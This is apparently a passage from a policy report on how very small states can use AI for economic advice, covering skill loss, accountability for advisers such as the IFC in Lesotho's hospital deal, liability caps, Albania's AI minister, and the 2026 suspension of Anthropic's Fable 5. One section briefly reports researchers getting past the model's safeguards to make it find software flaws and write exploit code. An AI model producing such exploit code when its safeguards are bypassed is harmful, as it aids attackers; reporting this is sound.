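| Later performance without AI | No access to AI | Used AI mainly to understand | Had AI do much of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: fractions solved | 77% | 76% | 65% |
| Shen and Tamkin: quiz score | 67% | 65–86% | 24–39% |
| Contractor and Reyes: test a week later, relative to no AI | – | 0.24 SD higher | 0.24 SD lower |

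The last figure comes from only seven students and could easily be due to chance. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less interested in learning. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups on a test beforehand, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation.

Better evidence comes from experiments that assigned people to different ways of using AI. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them people scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests when the design steered them towards explanation or their own effort. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of these experiments with about 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that an ordinary chatbot raised the students' scores on practice problems by 48 per cent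 but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions avoided some of this harm.

AI can also coach people who do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A ministry could copy this by having an official write the first draft of a budget paper and asking the AI system to criticise the draft without rewriting it.

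However, drafting before using AI may not always be best. The University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes an experiment in which about 100 law students completed a series of legal tasks. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early, while making sense of the legal materials, did better later without it. One of the researchers, Daniel Schwarcz, saw more risk in using AI to revise an analysis.

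### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The studies so far are mostly about people learning something new, but a finance ministry may also have an experienced economist whose skills could fade once an AI system takes over the routine work.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths that might become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the patients in each period could explain some of the fall.

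A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The less experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of procedures before using AI, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent after they stopped. The gain from before to after almost disappeared once the researchers took account of which doctor did each procedure. Experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

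So the beginners did better while they had the AI but learned little from it. Three of the seven did no more than 25 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of six doctors, linked AI in early training to better performance later.

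### From students and doctors to economists

Patent lawyers are probably closer to finance officials than any of these groups, since they write long technical documents whose mistakes may stay hidden for years. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without AI, but not the work of junior lawyers. AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to describe the same trial, says that participants also had to criticise existing drafts. Senior lawyers may learn more because they can recognise what is good or bad in the AI's draft. If economists are similar, senior officials would learn more from using AI than junior officials, who have more need to learn.

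However, a junior economist in a very small ministry may have no senior colleague to learn from. The American students who worked without AI could search the web and had a reading on the subject, but there may be no guide to an island's own budget. An AI system that explains tax buoyancy could be much better than having nobody to ask.

Economists also find out about their mistakes much later than programmers do. Faulty code often fails within seconds, and the programmer can learn from fixing it. A revenue forecast may take a year to prove wrong, and by then the official who accepted it may have left. So an economist who works without AI will not necessarily learn from mistakes as the developers did, unless somebody compares old forecasts with what happened.

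Officials in a small ministry also get less practice than the doctors, who did hundreds of procedures. The ministry prepares one budget a year and may negotiate a large loan once in five years, so its officials could lose these skills between uses even without AI. An AI system could help by giving them invented loans to practise on, if someone sets aside the time.

Time pressure is the main reason to expect worse results in a ministry than in a laboratory. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time to study, and they warn that people outside the experiment may use AI to finish sooner. They cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students in which the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as much time on homework as their classmates scored just as well in exams. An official with three other papers due the same week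 has a strong reason to use AI to finish quickly.

Managers may also overestimate how much their staff will learn. In the American college experiment, the students who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

An AI system could help with the one-person risk because it remains available when an official emigrates. If the departing debt analyst has recorded how the ministry's model works and why it uses certain figures, a successor could ask the AI system to explain those notes. But the system can also hide the loss of skill. When a resident adviser or a skilled official leaves, the next debt plan is late or visibly poor. With an AI system, the plan still arrives on time and reads just as well, so the minister may not realise that nobody left in the ministry can judge it.

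The ministry could find out whether its staff are gaining or losing skill by testing them. Once a year, someone from a regional centre could add three errors, such as a growth rate taken from a larger country, to an AI-written debt paper and give the officials a morning to find them without AI. New officials could take the same test in their first month. With so few people, one year's result would mean little, but if nobody found the wrong growth rate, the ministry would know what to teach next.

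## Who answers when the advice fails?

A government that lacks the skill to judge advice may also be unable to show afterwards who was at fault. In 2008 Lesotho, which at about two million people is slightly too large to count as a small state, signed an 18-year contract for a new national hospital. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private investment arm, had advised the government on the contract from the start. The contract collapsed in 2021, and five years later Lesotho's parliament was still arguing over the cost.

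### The hospital in Lesotho

Lesotho's government had thought about replacing its main hospital, the century-old Queen Elizabeth II in the capital, Maseru, since the 1970s. According to the World Bank's *Lesotho Health Network Public-Private Partnership (PPP)* (2016), the government first tried an expensive refurbishment, disliked the results, and in 2005 asked the World Bank Group how private companies could help. The group's International Finance Corporation (IFC) became the government's "transaction adviser". The IFC studied the project, structured the deal, wrote the bidding documents and the contract, and supported the government through the tender.

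In this kind of public-private partnership, a company helps finance a hospital, builds and runs it, and receives a yearly fee from the government. *A Dangerous Diversion* (2014), a critical report by the anti-poverty charity Oxfam, says the promise was much better care for the same annual cost as the old hospital.

Only two groups bid. The winner was Tšepong, a consortium led by the South African hospital company Netcare. The deal changed a great deal after the government had asked for final offers, as Hellowell (2019), in *Are public-private partnerships the future of healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa?*, shows. (Lesotho's currency, the loti, plural maloti, has the same value as the South African rand.)

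| | Request for final offers, 2007 | Final deal, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | 500 million maloti | 1,165 million maloti |
| Share from private finance | 20% | 66% |
| Yearly fee | 180 million maloti, the most the government said it could afford | 256 million maloti |

Some of the increase paid for another clinic, a neonatal intensive care unit, neurosurgery and MRI scanning, all of which the government had added. But the government negotiated the price of these additions with one consortium, when no rival could offer a lower price.

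The contract also raised the whole fee with inflation, although about 30 per cent of the consortium's costs were for financing and did not rise with prices. The contract's forecast for the 2015/16 fee was 432 million maloti. If inflation had applied only to the other 70 per cent, the fee would have been about 379 million. The consortium might then have asked for a higher fee at the start, so the government did not necessarily lose the full 53 million. Still, someone could have found the problem with a spreadsheet before the minister signed, and Oxfam blames the IFC for not correcting it.

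Other costs followed once the hospital opened in 2011. The fee covered up to 20,000 inpatients a year, with an extra charge for each one above that limit, and by 2015 the hospital was treating more than 27,000. The government also owed interest because it paid late. According to Hellowell, the health ministry had two full-time employees managing all its outsourced services, which took 52 per cent of the country's health budget in 2015. They could not monitor the consortium well enough to impose the penalties in the contract.

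The hospital's share of the budget is disputed. Oxfam put it at 51 per cent in 2013/14, or $67 million. Majoel Makhake, a health ministry official, said it was closer to 30 per cent, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Lesotho hospital PPIP under fire* (2014). Boston University researchers working for the IFC had calculated 41.2 per cent, and the World Bank gives an average of 34.8 per cent of the recurrent health budget for 2012–15. Unpaid bills may explain part of the disagreement. According to Hellowell's figures, the consortium billed the government for 575 million maloti in 2013/14 and received 464 million. If Oxfam counted the amount billed, the share the ministry paid would have been about 41 per cent.

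Patients got a much better hospital. The Boston University study found that the overall death rate was 41 per cent lower than at the old one, and the death rate for children with pneumonia was 65 per cent lower. Seventy per cent of extremely small newborns survived, whereas almost all had died before. Oxfam points out that the same study also recorded death rates that were 40 per cent higher on the medical wards and 27 per cent higher among women on the surgical wards. Changes in who came to the hospital could have affected any of these figures. *Learning from the End of the Public-Private Partnership* (McGuire, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later evaluation, with data from 2018, found results still generally better than at the old hospital.

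Critics may have paid too much attention to the consortium's profits. The deal's financial model forecast a return of 25.2 per cent a year for shareholders. Netcare's chief executive, Richard Friedland, called the claim that it would earn 25 per cent "grossly inaccurate". Both could be right, because the first figure is a forecast and Hellowell notes that the actual return is not public. But the shareholders had put in only 10.4 million maloti, so a 25 per cent return would be 2.6 million a year, about 1 per cent of the first fee. The consortium's loans, at roughly 12 to 13 per cent interest, would have cost almost 90 million in the first year.

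Lesotho paid an average of 0.6 per cent interest on its own debt in 2011/12, so public borrowing looks far cheaper. However, the World Bank told Oxfam that it could not lend the full amount on such easy terms.

By early 2021 the two sides were in arbitration over many disputes, and the hospital had dismissed nurses who went on strike. The health minister announced that the government would end the contract and reinstate the nurses, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Government to cut ties with Tsepong*. Netcare blamed the government, and Friedland said in The Citizen's *Netcare terminates partnership with Lesotho hospital over nonpayment* that fees of 275 million rand had gone unpaid since March. The government took over the hospital that August, about five years early.

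Kabi reported in *Tšepong agrees to termination of QMMH contract* that the finance minister put the cost of termination at 3 billion maloti and that the consortium wanted more. The sum before parliament in July 2026 was much smaller, at 237.9 million maloti, including about 84 million in interest. Mpesi (2026) reports in *PAC moves to block Netcare payout* that the government's debt office had accepted this liability, but the Auditor-General saw too little evidence of how it arose. Netcare had gone to court, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee wanted to withhold the money until the hospital's retired workers received their severance and pension benefits.

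### What happened to the adviser

The IFC received a success fee of $723,000, according to Oxfam Canada's *“Model hospital” for privatized African health care threatens to swamp country’s budget*. The fee was due when the government and the consortium signed. When the yearly cost rose 42 per cent above what the government had said it could afford, a cautious adviser might have advised the government to reopen the bidding. Doing so would have delayed the IFC's fee or cancelled it.

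This does not prove that the fee affected the advice. The sum was small for an organisation of the IFC's size, and the IFC's reputation may have mattered more. One of its directors was already recommending the project as a model for other countries in 2007, before anyone had signed the contract. An adviser that has done this will find it embarrassing to tell its client to drop the project.

The IFC has a reasonable defence. The government chose to add services, approved the price and paid its bills late. More patients came than expected, partly because the care was good. In its 2016 account, the World Bank largely attributes the costs to these factors and concludes that governments need longer support in managing such contracts. The IFC had provided some support. In 2013 it approved a $780,994 project to help Lesotho manage the hospital contract, according to its *Summary of Advisory Services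 Project Information* (2013). But a 2009 study for the IFC had already found that Lesotho lacked the expertise to do this.

By Bovens's definition of accountability, the World Bank Group gave an explanation, but nobody with power over the IFC judged it. A senior health ministry official told Oxfam, "We're in this because of them." In *Why is the World Bank Group dragging its feet*, Oxfam complains that the IFC offered no substantive response on the financial damage. The accounts by Oxfam, Hellowell and the World Bank describe no repayment of the success fee, no compensation and no independent ruling on the advice. The consequence for the IFC was damage to its reputation. Lesotho's taxpayers were left with the bill, Netcare lost the contract, and retired ward attendants were asking parliament for their money.

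Lesotho would have had difficulty suing the IFC, whose founding treaty bars member states from taking it to court (Overheid.nl, 1965). A contract can still allow arbitration, in which private judges settle the dispute, but the contract can also leave very little to recover.

Lesotho's agreement with the IFC may have had different terms, but two recent draft agreements for Lebanon, a much larger country, show how limited an adviser's liability can be. One, the IFC's *Transaction Advisory Services Agreement* for a gas and power project, would pay the IFC $75,000 at the start and $2.625 million when the project contracts were signed, so about 97 per cent of its pay would depend on a deal. If Lebanon dropped the project after the IFC recommended a structure but before it delivered the contracts, the IFC would receive a termination fee of $262,500.

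The draft makes the IFC liable only if arbitrators in London find gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and then for no more than its fees. The IFC does not warrant that its projections are accurate. Lebanon would give up any claim over conflicts of interest, including cases where another part of the World Bank Group had invested in a bidder. The IFC draft for an aviation project has the same limits. If Lesotho had signed similar terms and won its case, it could have recovered at most $723,000, which would have covered about four days of the hospital's costs in 2013/14.

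### Who answers under four arrangements

A small finance ministry that takes AI advice will usually have a simpler contract than Lesotho's, but it faces the same question. The table applies Bovens's definition to four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who must explain the advice | Who can question and judge them | What they could lose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident adviser | The adviser, chiefly to the donor | The donor and the ministry, but seldom parliament | The posting | A public body in the host country that can call the adviser to account |
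| Consultancy | The firm | The ministry, and a court or arbitrator | Some of the fee and future work | A penalty in proportion to the harm |
| Consultancy using AI | The firm, if it kept a record of what the AI system did | The same, if they know that the firm used AI | The same | A full explanation of where the advice came from |
| Ministry's own AI subscription | The official who used it | The minister, auditors and parliament | The official's job or reputation; for the provider, a subscription | An outside adviser who answers for this particular advice |

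A government can fill some of these gaps by changing the terms on which it engages advisers, as Botswana did by putting foreign experts into its own civil service. A consultancy that uses AI still owes its client a sound report, whichever tool produces an error, and the fee partly pays for that obligation. But a very small client has less influence over the firm, because losing the business of a country of 12,000 people would barely affect the firm's income.

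In the ministry with its own subscription, everyone who must answer for the advice lives in the country, and parliament can summon them. This is an improvement on Lesotho, where the committee could summon hospital managers and health officials but had no power over the IFC. But a junior economist with a $20 subscription may take all the blame for a mistake, including the share that would otherwise have fallen on a consultancy. An official who expects this has a reason to hide the use of AI. The ministry would do better to punish officials for failing to check the advice than for asking for it.

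### Contracts and refunds

AI companies limit their liability in much the same way as the IFC. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for business customers capped their liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, and made the customer responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's terms for individuals set the cap at the same amount or $100, whichever was greater. A large government can negotiate its own terms, but a ministry with 20 accounts probably has to accept the standard ones.

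Those 20 accounts cost $4,800 a year. If a ministry borrowed $20 million at 5 per cent because an AI system had used the wrong figure for tax buoyancy, it would pay $1 million a year in interest. A refund of the full year's subscription would cover less than two days of that interest.

There are good reasons to cap a supplier's liability. A company that had to cover every customer's budget losses could not charge only $20 a month, and might refuse to serve finance ministries. An adviser that had to pay for every failed project might work only for governments that hardly needed advice. A small state is therefore unlikely to recover its losses from either, and should concentrate on what it can withhold.

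Australia, a far larger country, recovered part of a consulting fee in 2025. Its employment department had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment. It said the recommendations were unaffected.

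The refund was a real consequence, and the publicity probably hurt Deloitte more. But the refund came only because the errors were easy to prove and an outsider had found them, as in Newfoundland and Labrador. If the report had contained real references and a bad judgement about the system, the department would have had a much weaker claim to a refund.

A very small state could get a similar result without a dispute by holding back part of the fee. A contract for a port study could let the government withhold 30 per cent until an official has opened every source and rerun the main calculation. The government would not need a lawyer in London to recover the money, because it would still have it. The delay should be longer for advice on a large project. If Lesotho had held back half of the success fee until the hospital's third year, and paid it only if the yearly cost was within 10 per cent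 of the forecast, the IFC would have had more reason to question the patient numbers. An adviser may ask for a higher fee in return, since it cannot control how well the government manages the contract.

### Disclosure and records of AI advice

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses that require suppliers to disclose their use of AI, and a small state could copy them for free. But a statement that a firm "used AI tools" doesn't help an auditor much. A more useful clause would require the firm to name the model and version, provide the questions and answers behind each main recommendation, and name the person who checked them.

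The same records can exist inside government. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology minister. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts to appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. His department had refused a first request because it covered personal as well as official use, then granted one for official use alone.

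These questions were fairly harmless, but the release supports a serious argument for AI advice. A minister who talks to a resident adviser over dinner leaves no record, and both may later remember the conversation differently. An AI system can record the exact question and answer, and the time of each. An auditor could then count a minister's attempts to get a favourable answer, and could also see if an official had deleted the system's warning about a loan from the cabinet paper.

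Lesotho's experience strengthens the argument because it shows how hard human advice can be to inspect. Hellowell assessed the hospital partnership for the World Bank in 2013, but the data from that work are confidential, so he had to use other material for his later article. Commercial confidentiality also hindered Oxfam when it tried to work out why costs had risen. Parliament might have learned more from a full log of AI advice on the same contract than it could from Hellowell or Oxfam.

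A log records what the system wrote, but not why it recommended one option over another. If an auditor asks the system to explain, it will produce new text that may have little to do with how it arrived at the first answer. A human adviser can also give a false explanation, but a committee can question the adviser under oath and compare the answers with what colleagues say. The log also doesn't show whether the minister believed the advice or had already decided.

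Logs can disappear too. An official who uses a personal account can delete a conversation, or leave the ministry and keep the account. Ministers who expect journalists to read their questions may stop using the official system for anything sensitive. An office of ten people can keep records more easily if everyone uses ministry-owned accounts and attaches the relevant conversations to each cabinet paper. This takes a few minutes and requires no special software.

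Public access is harder to arrange. Vanuatu and the Cook Islands have freedom of information laws, but some of their neighbours do not, and a tiny ministry might have nobody to remove confidential material before releasing records. It could at least give them to the auditor.

### Auditors and parliamentary committees

Lesotho's Auditor-General and parliamentary committee were doing useful work in July 2026. The Auditor-General required more than the debt office's acknowledgement before accepting a large debt, and the committee heard from former hospital workers about broken promises. But the government had signed the contract almost 18 years earlier, and the useful decision left for parliament was whom to pay first.

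A committee could do more good before the contract is signed. Hellowell recommends that independent agencies challenge new partnership proposals, and that governments consider whether they have the staff to manage them. In Lesotho, a committee that saw the yearly fee rise far above the government's limit could have asked the IFC to explain publicly why the government could now afford it. The committee would not have needed to understand hospital finance to ask this. The IFC might have refused to attend, but the government could have made attendance a condition of the IFC's advisory contract.

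The same condition could apply to consultants who use AI. If a ministry uses its own AI system, the committee would have to question the official, since a foreign provider is unlikely to send someone to discuss one island's port. An official has relied on the system too much if they cannot tell the committee who checked the advice, what assumptions about the country it was based on, and what would make it wrong.

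This may still fail in a very small state, as Tuvalu's poor marks for parliamentary scrutiny of audits suggest. Members of parliament may be ministers' relatives, and an audit office with a handful of staff may be years behind. Sharing auditors can help the audit office, but it would not help with a parliament that does not want to hear the findings. Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu have already formed joint teams of auditors to work on government accounts, and such a team could also review the AI records behind one large decision in each country every year.

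### Whether AI laws cover policy advice

Laws made for AI do little to settle who is accountable for bad economic policy advice. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it bans or lists as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, along with uses in policing, migration, courts and elections, but it does not include economic policy advice. A system that assesses one family's claim for a benefit is therefore high-risk under the Act, while one that advises a minister to cut that benefit for everybody generally is not.

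Some lighter duties may apply. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training material. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A finance ministry could easily claim this exception for a budget paper, though doing so would at least put a person's name to the paper.

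The Act applies directly to Cyprus, Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta, which are EU members with fewer than 1.5 million people each. Tuvalu and St Lucia may benefit if a provider improves its product for the European market, but they can't ask a European regulator to rule on a slanted tax paper.

Liability law has a similar gap. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a treasury's loss on a bad loan. In 2025, the European Commission gave up on a separate AI liability law.

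The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, may cover slightly more cases. The small states Andorra, Iceland and San Marino signed it on the first day. The convention concerns government uses of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it requires countries to provide accountability and remedies. A secret system that wrote most of a government's policies might well threaten democracy, but an ordinary mistake about port traffic would not, even if it cost the country a tenth of its budget. The convention also leaves enforcement mainly to each country's own institutions and doesn't provide small states with staff to apply its standards.

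For most economic advice, then, the relevant law is the older, more ordinary law on contracts and public spending, and whatever the constitution says about ministers.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania (population about 2.4 million), announced that an AI system called Diella would join the cabinet as minister for public procurement. He said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella began as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The state's information agency developed it with Microsoft.

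In a small country, the official who awards a contract may be the bidder's cousin, so using software to compare bids could seem fairer. But someone still has to write the criteria the software uses, and that person may also be related to a bidder.

Responsibility stayed with Rama rather than passing to the software. Albania's constitution expects ministers to be people, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. Diella "addressed" parliament through a video of a woman in traditional dress. Some members shouted at the screen, but they could not penalize the system by dismissing it or get it to explain what its developers had decided.

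In December 2025, the agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The investigation concerned the agency's own contracts and did not show that Diella had favoured anybody. But it was people who had to answer to the investigators for their conduct.

Calling an AI system a minister could weaken accountability even if the law stays the same. A company that loses a tender may not know whether to complain to the procurement office, the developers or the prime minister, and each can blame the others. The same can happen in a finance ministry with no virtual minister if people get used to saying that "the system" recommended a loan. A cabinet could prevent some of this by accepting only papers that name an official who has checked the advice and will defend it before parliament.

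## Can a small state change or leave its AI adviser?

A ministry's main sanction against an AI provider is to stop using its system. An official who defends the system's advice before parliament can lose their job over it, while the provider risks only losing a customer. Governments had a similar option with human advisers. Singapore's could have stopped inviting its adviser Albert Winsemius, and Botswana's could let a foreign economist's contract run out. If a ministry cannot stop using an AI system, it can still complain, but the provider has little reason to respond.

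Even the power to leave is a weak sanction when the customer is tiny. Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, calls a small state's contract "a rounding error to a global supplier" in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*. That article was about national identity systems, which cost far more than chatbot accounts. A provider that loses a ministry's 20 accounts loses $4,800 a year and may not notice. Leaving mostly protects the ministry, by limiting how long officials have to put up with poor advice, a higher price or a worse product.

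### How access can get worse

A provider can effectively raise its price by giving subscribers less use for the same fee. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened its limits on paying users at peak hours because it was short of computing capacity, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A ministry on a fixed subscription could face such a cut in the week before the budget.

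Providers also change their products. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September, less than three months after releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic released an upgraded version, cut costs for some users, adjusted its safety filters and added privacy protections for businesses. Most customers probably welcomed these changes, but the changes made earlier bias tests outdated. Once a provider retires a model, an auditor can't rerun the question behind an old decision.

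Shareef proposes that suppliers give notice of changes that affect who qualifies for a public service, and that they place a copy of the model in escrow with a third party, which would release it under agreed conditions. A government could ask for the same terms for policy advice. A leading AI company is unlikely to hand over its most valuable asset to keep a $4,800 customer, but it could easily give notice of changes.

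### The June 2026 withdrawal

A provider's home government can also cut off its foreign customers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

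On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export controls, the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

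The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says it found that several weaker models could do the same.

Birchall (2026) suggests in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with the administration's hostility to Anthropic. AI Frontiers finds it plausible that officials wanted to block the model for everybody and used export controls because they were available. On either account, a foreign finance ministry could have lost access because of a dispute it had no part in.

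The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, while foreign partners waited longer. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026, in Fortune). A foreign minister might reasonably find this alarming, but Anthropic describes only one change to the model's behaviour, a stronger filter against the hacking technique, and there is no evidence that the government altered the model's economic advice.

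The stronger filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. An official fixing the code of a revenue model could get help from a different AI model than the one the ministry tested.

OpenAI's customers were also affected. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. For the last five days of June, neither company's newest model was generally available. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that companies now need permission in practice, whatever the wording of the executive order.

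In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A small state therefore cannot look up the rules that might cut off its access to its AI adviser.

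### What foreign customers lost

Foreign customers had Fable 5 for three days, then lost access for 19. *Claude Fable 5 Was Switched Off*, a blog post from 13 June 2026 by a paying customer in South Africa, describes opening the software to test the model and finding only a message that it was unavailable. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access.

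The practical damage was probably small. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable 5, remained available, as did open-weight models only months behind. It adds that most work does not need the most capable model. A ministry using Opus 4.8 to check a port study, for example, would not have been affected.

Losing every American model would be much worse, especially for a ministry that had used one for years. If the ministry had six weeks to prepare a budget, a 19-day gap would take up almost half of that time. The ministry would also have no effective way to object. Birchall describes European companies' alarm at learning that a foreign government could act with "no warning and no appeal". Anthropic could at least negotiate with officials in Washington. It won its access back partly by promising them earlier access to new models, faster reports of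 misuse and staff to help with testing, but a small state has nothing similar to offer.

Sanctions could have the same effect on a single institution. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email. Lawfare recounts that Microsoft denied stopping or suspending services to the court. The facts remain disputed, but a small state whose leaders fall out with Washington could not safely assume that its accounts would keep working.

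### Lock-in and Rwanda's tender

Lock-in can keep a customer with a supplier it wants to leave. In 2021 Rwanda, a much larger country of about 14 million people, issued a public tender for a new database system. It said it was "experiencing a very high cost for support and licensing for Oracle systems" and wanted to move to an affordable system, according to Agência Pública.

The tender shows that Rwanda wanted to leave Oracle, but not that it did or that Oracle had treated it unfairly. A tender can also be a bargaining move, because a supplier may cut its price if it thinks the customer might leave. This works only if the customer has an alternative and enough staff to switch.

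Switching chatbots can be as easy as opening another account, whereas leaving a database supplier is hard because other software depends on the database. An official who pastes a consultant's report into a new system may get a useful answer within minutes. Switching gets harder as a ministry stores years of conversations with one provider, connects the system to its accounts and builds special tools around it. Staff also learn which questions work and which mistakes to expect. Free subscriptions like Malta's can create these habits before a government has chosen a supplier.

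Suppose a provider doubles its price from $20 to $40 a month per account while a rival still charges $20. Staying would cost a ministry with 20 accounts an extra $4,800 a year. If an official needed three months to move its files and rebuild its tools, at a cost of $15,000, the move would take more than three years to pay for itself, and the ministry might sensibly stay. If the move took two weeks, it would cost about $2,300 and pay for itself in under six months.

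The ministry can keep the cost of switching providers down by storing documents, instructions and important answers in ordinary files on its own computers. Larger customers also give it some protection, because a provider that sells the same subscription worldwide can't easily raise the price just for one island. A consultancy that builds a custom budget tool can raise its price more easily, because nobody else buys that tool and there is no public price to compare it with.

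Changing providers would not help a ministry whose staff can no longer work without AI. A ministry could check for this by preparing one routine paper a year without its usual system, then preparing the same paper with its backup system. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies review model updates and their dependence on suppliers every three or six months. A ministry of four people would probably do this review once a year, ideally well before the budget.

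### The alternatives compared

| Arrangement | Cost | Quality | Privacy | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two providers | $4,800 a year for 20 more accounts, or $960 for four | Close to the best available | Two foreign companies receive data | Someone to keep the backup ready |
| Open-weight model on the ministry's own machines | Equipment and a technician's time | Limited by the equipment | Data can stay in the ministry | A technician, and someone to cover absences |
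| Open-weight model run by a trusted host | Usage fees | Some months behind the best | The host receives data | Someone to choose and monitor the host |
| National system | About $2.5 million to build, in Jamaica's case | Depends on the underlying model and local data | Data can stay in the country | A development team, plus officials to check answers |
| Shared regional service | Split between members or paid by donors | The same models, with better testing | Depends on the rules between members | A small shared team, plus a contact in each ministry |

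### Two providers

With four accounts at a second provider, a small ministry could carry on if the first provider failed or raised its price, and could get a second opinion on large decisions. This is the cheapest protection and probably the best place for most ministries to start.

A backup from a second company protects much less against a government order if both companies are American. GPT-5.6 was restricted at the same time as Fable 5 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A ministry could choose a backup from another country, such as France's Mistral, but Mistral's models are weaker than the leading American ones. Using a Chinese service would spread the political risk, but it would give the ministry's questions to a company that answers to Beijing.

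A second provider also means a second set of data rules. Anthropic's policy was to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. An official who uploaded a confidential loan offer would have left a copy with the company for a month. The ministry could use only a system it runs itself for such documents.

### Open-weight models

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it, changes it or goes out of business. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its internal numbers, or weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that US court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate such models. But Khawam adds that export controls can still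 work at certain chokepoints. Companies that host the model or sell the chips to run it would be obvious places to apply them.

The equipment needed to run a model can be modest. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in November about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop. The "27B" indicates about 27 billion weights. If each is compressed to half a byte, as is common, they fill about 13.5 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights would need about 500 gigabytes at the same compression, which would require an expensive server, reliable power and cooling.

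A small model on a laptop might be good enough to summarise a report or find the growth assumption in a port study, but it would be a poor choice for designing a new tax system without other help. It would keep working without the internet. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's undersea cable in January 2022, the main island waited about five weeks for repairs.

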